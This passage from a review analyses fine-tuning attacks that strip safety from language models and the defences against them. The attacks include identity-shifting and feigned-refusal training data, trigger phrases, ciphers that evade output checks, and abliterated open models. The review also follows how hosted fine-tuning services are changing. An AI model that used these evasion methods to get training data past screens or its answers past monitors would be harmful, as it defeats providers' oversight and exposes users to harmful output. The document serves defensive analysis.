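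Adaptive regularisation kept the harmful rate between 1.67% and 9.06% for all five models trained on openly harmful data. Its weaker results on identity-shifting data probably come from the critic. The requests in those data are ordinary and the answers harmless, so neither a probe for harmful requests nor a judge of the answers has much to detect. The risk score would then stay low and the limit loose. Goel and colleagues also trained two models on openly harmful data with fixed regularisation weights, and the harmful rate exceeded 89% when only 10% of the weight was on staying close to the original model. Adaptive regularisation therefore still depends partly on recognising bad data, although it doesn't have to reject a file outright.

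It is hard to judge from the tests how much adaptive regularisation would limit useful fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five models scored higher with adaptive regularisation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning had made four of the five worse at those problems than they were before. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.16% to 74.07% with ordinary training and to 78.54% with the defence. The defence keeps the model close to the original, which helps when training harms performance but might reduce the gains for a customer whose training works well.

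The added computing load is modest. The version with the probe takes no longer than ordinary training and needs about 25% more memory if the provider stores the original model's predictions in advance. The version with the judge takes 17.5% longer.

### Making the original model harder to corrupt

A provider can also prepare the model before any customer trains it. Qi, Panda and colleagues further trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. Given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the new version 4.5%. General helpfulness, measured by win rate against a reference model, fell slightly from 51.8% to 49.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning then did less damage to the new version's safety than to the original's, but adversarial fine-tuning could still corrupt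 it.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of preparation with a change to the customer's training. In the first stage, the provider gives the model safety training that also makes the penalty on harmful answers nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect the penalty. A flat penalty has a small gradient, so a harmful example in a customer's file barely changes the weights at first.

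In the second stage, the training gives each example in a batch its own weight. The model compares how likely it is to give the customer's answer *y* to request *x* with how likely it is to give a standard refusal:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(\text{refusal} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\,r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,r_j/\tau}}$$

If the model is more likely to refuse, *r* is low and the example gets a small weight. The constant τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ at 1, an example whose *r* is 3 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much.

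Antibody was tested on files of 1,000 examples, of which 20% were openly harmful and the rest were maths problems. On Llama-2-7B, harmful answers fell from 23.94% with ordinary training to 1.24%, and maths accuracy rose from 10.90% to 15.07%. Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B ended with harmful rates below 1% and slightly better accuracy. Results were worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 24.18% of answers were still harmful and the task score fell from 61.43 to 58.10.

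Nguyen and colleagues didn't include implicitly harmful data in their main experiments. They define a harmful example as a harmful request paired with a compliant answer, and identity-shifting data contain no such pairs. The weighting might even work against the provider. A safe model is more likely to give a helpful answer to an ordinary request than a refusal, so an identity-shifting example could get as much weight as an honest one. The first stage might still help, but the provider flattens the penalty using openly harmful examples, and the tests don't show that this would slow training on data with only innocent requests and answers.

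The next table compares the defences. The last row is for checks on the deployed model's answers, which leave the training alone.

| Defence | Harmful rate after identity-shifting training, without → with defence | Cost to useful fine-tuning | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safety examples | 87.3% → 13.0% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Not measured | Add refusals to every file |
| Constrained objective | 79.5% → 8.1% (Llama-2); 22.83% → 20.17% (Qwen2.5-7B) | Up to 4.3 points on Llama-2, almost none on Gemma | Compare each token with the original model |
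| Secret safety prompt | 89.45% → 0.36% (Llama-2); 48.72% → 4.7% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.03 on each of two tasks scored from 0 to 1 | Guard the prompt and add it to every conversation |
| Adaptive regularisation | 19.67% → 0.83% (Llama-3.1-8B); 22.83% → 16.00% (Qwen2.5-7B) | None found on maths | Score the risk of each batch |
| Antibody | Not in the main tests | None on maths, 3.3 points on general instructions | Repeat the safety training and weight every example |
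| Output checks | No comparable test | None, but false alarms during use | Read every answer |

The rates in different rows come from different versions of the attack and different ways of counting harm, so the 0.36% for the secret prompt, which was measured by checking for refusal phrases, doesn't show that the prompt protects Llama-2 better than the constrained objective does. None of the figures covers feigned-refusal data.

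### Checking what the deployed model writes

A check on the model's answers can catch harmful ones regardless of how the model learned to write them. In the 2023 tests, the GPT-4 judge passed all ten identity-shifting examples. But after GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on them, the same judge gave the worst possible score to 87.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests.

The judge's own scores define the 87.3%, so it isn't a detection rate and leaves out any harmful answers the judge overlooked. Still, human scorers mostly agreed with the judge about which answers were harmful. The choice of checker also matters, since the public classifiers of 2023 missed most of the openly harmful answers that GPT-4 caught. An expensive model may not be necessary, since Goel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of harm and those of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model.

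The checker must process the request as well as the answer, since the same list of chemicals may be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another. It must also process the whole answer, or feigned refusals will pass. If a service displays answers as the model writes them, the provider must either keep checking while the user reads or hold the text back until the check is complete, which makes the service slower.

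Trigger phrases are less of a problem for an output filter than for tests before release. The model that Qi and colleagues trained with a trigger looked nearly safe when questioned without the trigger phrase, but if someone used the phrase to get a harmful answer, the filter could still check that answer. Ciphers are harder to handle because a filter can't assess an answer it can't decode.

Even an imperfect check can expose a corrupted model quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a check misses 10% of harmful answers and an attacker prompts a tuned model to produce 20. About two would reach the attacker. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all of the first three would be only 0.1%, so the provider would almost certainly have a warning by then. It could suspend the model and reread the training file more closely. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because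 a checker that handles one subject badly will tend to miss harmful answers about it every time.

False alarms also add up with use. If the same check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, an honest customer whose model wrote 100,000 answers a month would get about 100 flags, more than the attacker's 18. The provider would therefore have to judge each model by the share of its answers flagged, which is 90% for the attacker's model and 0.1% for the honest customer's.

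## How much does this matter as access to fine-tuning changes?

The risk described so far depends on a provider that accepts customers' training files for a closed model, one whose weights it doesn't release. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on closed models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as did Egler and colleagues, and OpenAI is now shutting that service down. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it without a provider looking at the data.

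### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start training jobs themselves. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access immediately. On 2 July OpenAI also cut off organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which will happen soon for most of them. In October OpenAI set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including their tuned versions. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 just before the January training deadline can use the result for little more than a week. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of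 GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. So by mid-January, OpenAI's standard service should no longer run any of the models that Egler and colleagues corrupted. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it doesn't specify whether this covers tuned models.

In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and prompting is "now cheaper and faster". OpenAI gives no safety reason there or in its published timeline. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company wanted to save money. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for vendors as well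 as users, but he didn't specify the risks.

In its October announcement, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Its policy promises at least six months before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may be treating these models as specialised variants, which get three months under the same policy, so the short notice is poor evidence of a safety problem.

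Without access to fine-tuning, OpenAI's customers will still be able to put a role instruction in a prompt. But the identity-shifting instruction didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo without the fine-tuning. If newer models resist it at least as well, closing the fine-tuning service will stop the identity-shifting attack, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Where hosted fine-tuning continues

Microsoft extended access for some customers before OpenAI began to withdraw it. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, posted in February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote that existing customers could keep training those two models and that others had until 31 March to become customers. Training would last at least until the end of September 2026 (the post says 31 September, which doesn't exist), and the tuned models would run until 31 March 2027. Microsoft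 promised only that minimum, so the extension may already have ended.

Microsoft planned to allow fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 family until it retires the base model, and to keep the tuned models available for another year. A tuned GPT-4.1 could therefore run at Microsoft long after OpenAI has shut down its tuned versions. According to the post, "hundreds of customers" had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

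At both companies, tuned models will remain available after the last training jobs end. A customer who corrupted a model in 2026 could still be using it in 2027, when screening new training files would not help. The provider would have to catch the model's harmful answers or audit the old training file, if it still had it.

According to Sawers, Google still offers fine-tuning of Gemini to businesses, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. He doesn't discuss what either company screens, which matters because protection can differ a great deal between services that look the same to a customer.

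Some newer services train open-weight models for the customer. Crusoe, a cloud company, launched one in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), the customer chooses an open model, uploads a dataset, adjusts the settings and submits the job. The article describes no check of the data, though Crusoe may run one. When training ends, the customer can download the weights and use them anywhere.

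Screening achieves less under this arrangement, because a customer whose file Crusoe rejected could train the same open model on rented hardware. Defences that require control of every conversation, such as a secret safety prompt or a filter on answers, stop working once the customer has the weights. But customers can also have Crusoe host the tuned model, which puts Crusoe in much the same position as OpenAI. It can read the training file, question the model and check what the model writes.

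### Models without a provider

Role prompts and feigned refusals are used to get harmful training data past a screen, so people who train an open-weight model on their own machines don't need them and can use openly harmful data. They don't even have to train the model themselves, because other people publish versions with the safeguards already removed.

These versions have become common. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July. His count covers several labels for such models, so the two figures don't reliably show growth between May and July, but the tenfold rise since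 2024 is too large for a change of labels to explain.

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report from the same month as NPR's, cites figures from the developer of one tool for removing safeguards. He said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. Nobody seems to have checked his numbers independently, and one person can account for many downloads. Still, 13 million is far more than Microsoft's hundreds of fine-tuning customers. The newspaper's own test is easier to trust. Its reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused.

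Users no longer need to run such a model themselves. In September 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai began selling access to altered open models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser or an API (SC Media, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*). By late October it had a cheaper version. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, Wright (2026) criticised this version for arriving in the same week as the disclosure of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Unlike a model that users run themselves, the service has a provider that could refuse harmful requests, but it leaves customers to set up their own moderation. It launched without robust identity checks.

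The company's co-founder argues that defenders need such models to imitate attackers and find weaknesses quickly. SC Media reports that some security firms agree, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for the same work. Datasets from the firms that fine-tune are difficult to screen because they could contain simulated attacks and instructions to cooperate with them. A filter or an auditor could easily mistake an honest security firm for a malicious customer.

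When no provider screens the data, the remaining decisions are up to the companies that develop open models and the sites that share them. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones stayed up. Removing a model also doesn't delete the copies people have already made. Developers can act earlier by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. A model that was never trained on how to make a weapon can give away less information when its refusals fail. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that this is enough. He told the Financial Times that such a model might be too naive to notice malicious use.

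### Has anyone used the two patterns outside research?

The press reports of 2026 describe real misuse of AI models, but none of their cases involves identity-shifting or feigned-refusal data. Most of WXXI News's examples of misuse of altered models come from online posts. Several accounts on X said they had used such models to generate pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a removal tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. The report also says that people have used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence, but it attributes none of those cases to fine-tuning.

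A lack of public reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried the patterns, because the providers hold nearly all the relevant records and an attacker whose file was accepted has good reason to keep quiet. Even the providers' records may not contain enough detail to identify an attack later.

Egler and colleagues got both patterns past a commercial service's checks, but this doesn't show how often people other than researchers upload such data. That is why the earlier estimates of false alarms had to use an invented number of malicious jobs.

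### Is dataset screening still worth the trouble?

An attacker gains extra capability from corrupting a hosted model only if that model is better than the open ones. OpenAI's newest tunable models date from April 2025, so they were 19 months old by November 2026. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically caught up with the leading closed ones within six to twelve months. The International AI Safety Report, cited by WXXI News, also puts them less than a year behind. Age is a rough guide to ability, and GPT-4.1, one of the tunable models, may still be better at some tasks. But someone who wants a capable model that never refuses would probably do better with an altered version of a recent open one.

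The open model is also less trouble for an attacker. To corrupt a hosted model, an attacker has to open an account, pay for training and leave a copy of the training data with a company that may test the resulting model. Someone who downloads an altered model avoids all of this. Screening OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning jobs therefore probably does little to limit what a determined attacker can get.

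This argument would fail if a provider let customers tune a model close to the best available. A lead of less than a year over open models can matter a lot in cybersecurity, where the strongest closed models have begun to write code that exploits the flaws they find. If customers could fine-tune such a model, ten identity-shifting examples might give an attacker a capability that no open model has. OpenAI has ruled this out for its own service by adding no new models during the wind-down. For Google and Amazon, the risk depends on which models they let customers tune and how far those models are ahead of open ones.

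A provider that is responsible for how customers use its models also has reason to screen them even when the model is old and an attacker could use a free one instead. A provider that hosts a tuned model produces every answer on its own machines and sells it under its own policies. If the model helps someone commit fraud, the harm to the victim is the same even if a free model could have given the same help.

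The same is true of customers who damage a model's safety by accident. A company that tunes a support assistant on ordinary data for its website may expose thousands of people to a model that has lost some of its refusals. They weren't looking for an unrestricted model, so the 6,000 such models on Hugging Face are irrelevant to them. An audit that tests the trained model's responses might find the problem before the public does. For hosted services, this may now be the better argument for audits, since it applies to every customer and doesn't depend on attackers choosing an inconvenient route.

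Even so, the customers who train models most heavily may be moving to methods that leave auditors less to read. Sawers writes that Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, told developers that most teams now improve their products by changing prompts and tools, while a small elite trains models more than ever. That elite uses continuous reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts at real work. A reviewer may have no finished file of model answers to search for a repeated instruction, and would then have to examine the tasks and scoring rules and retest the model as it changes.
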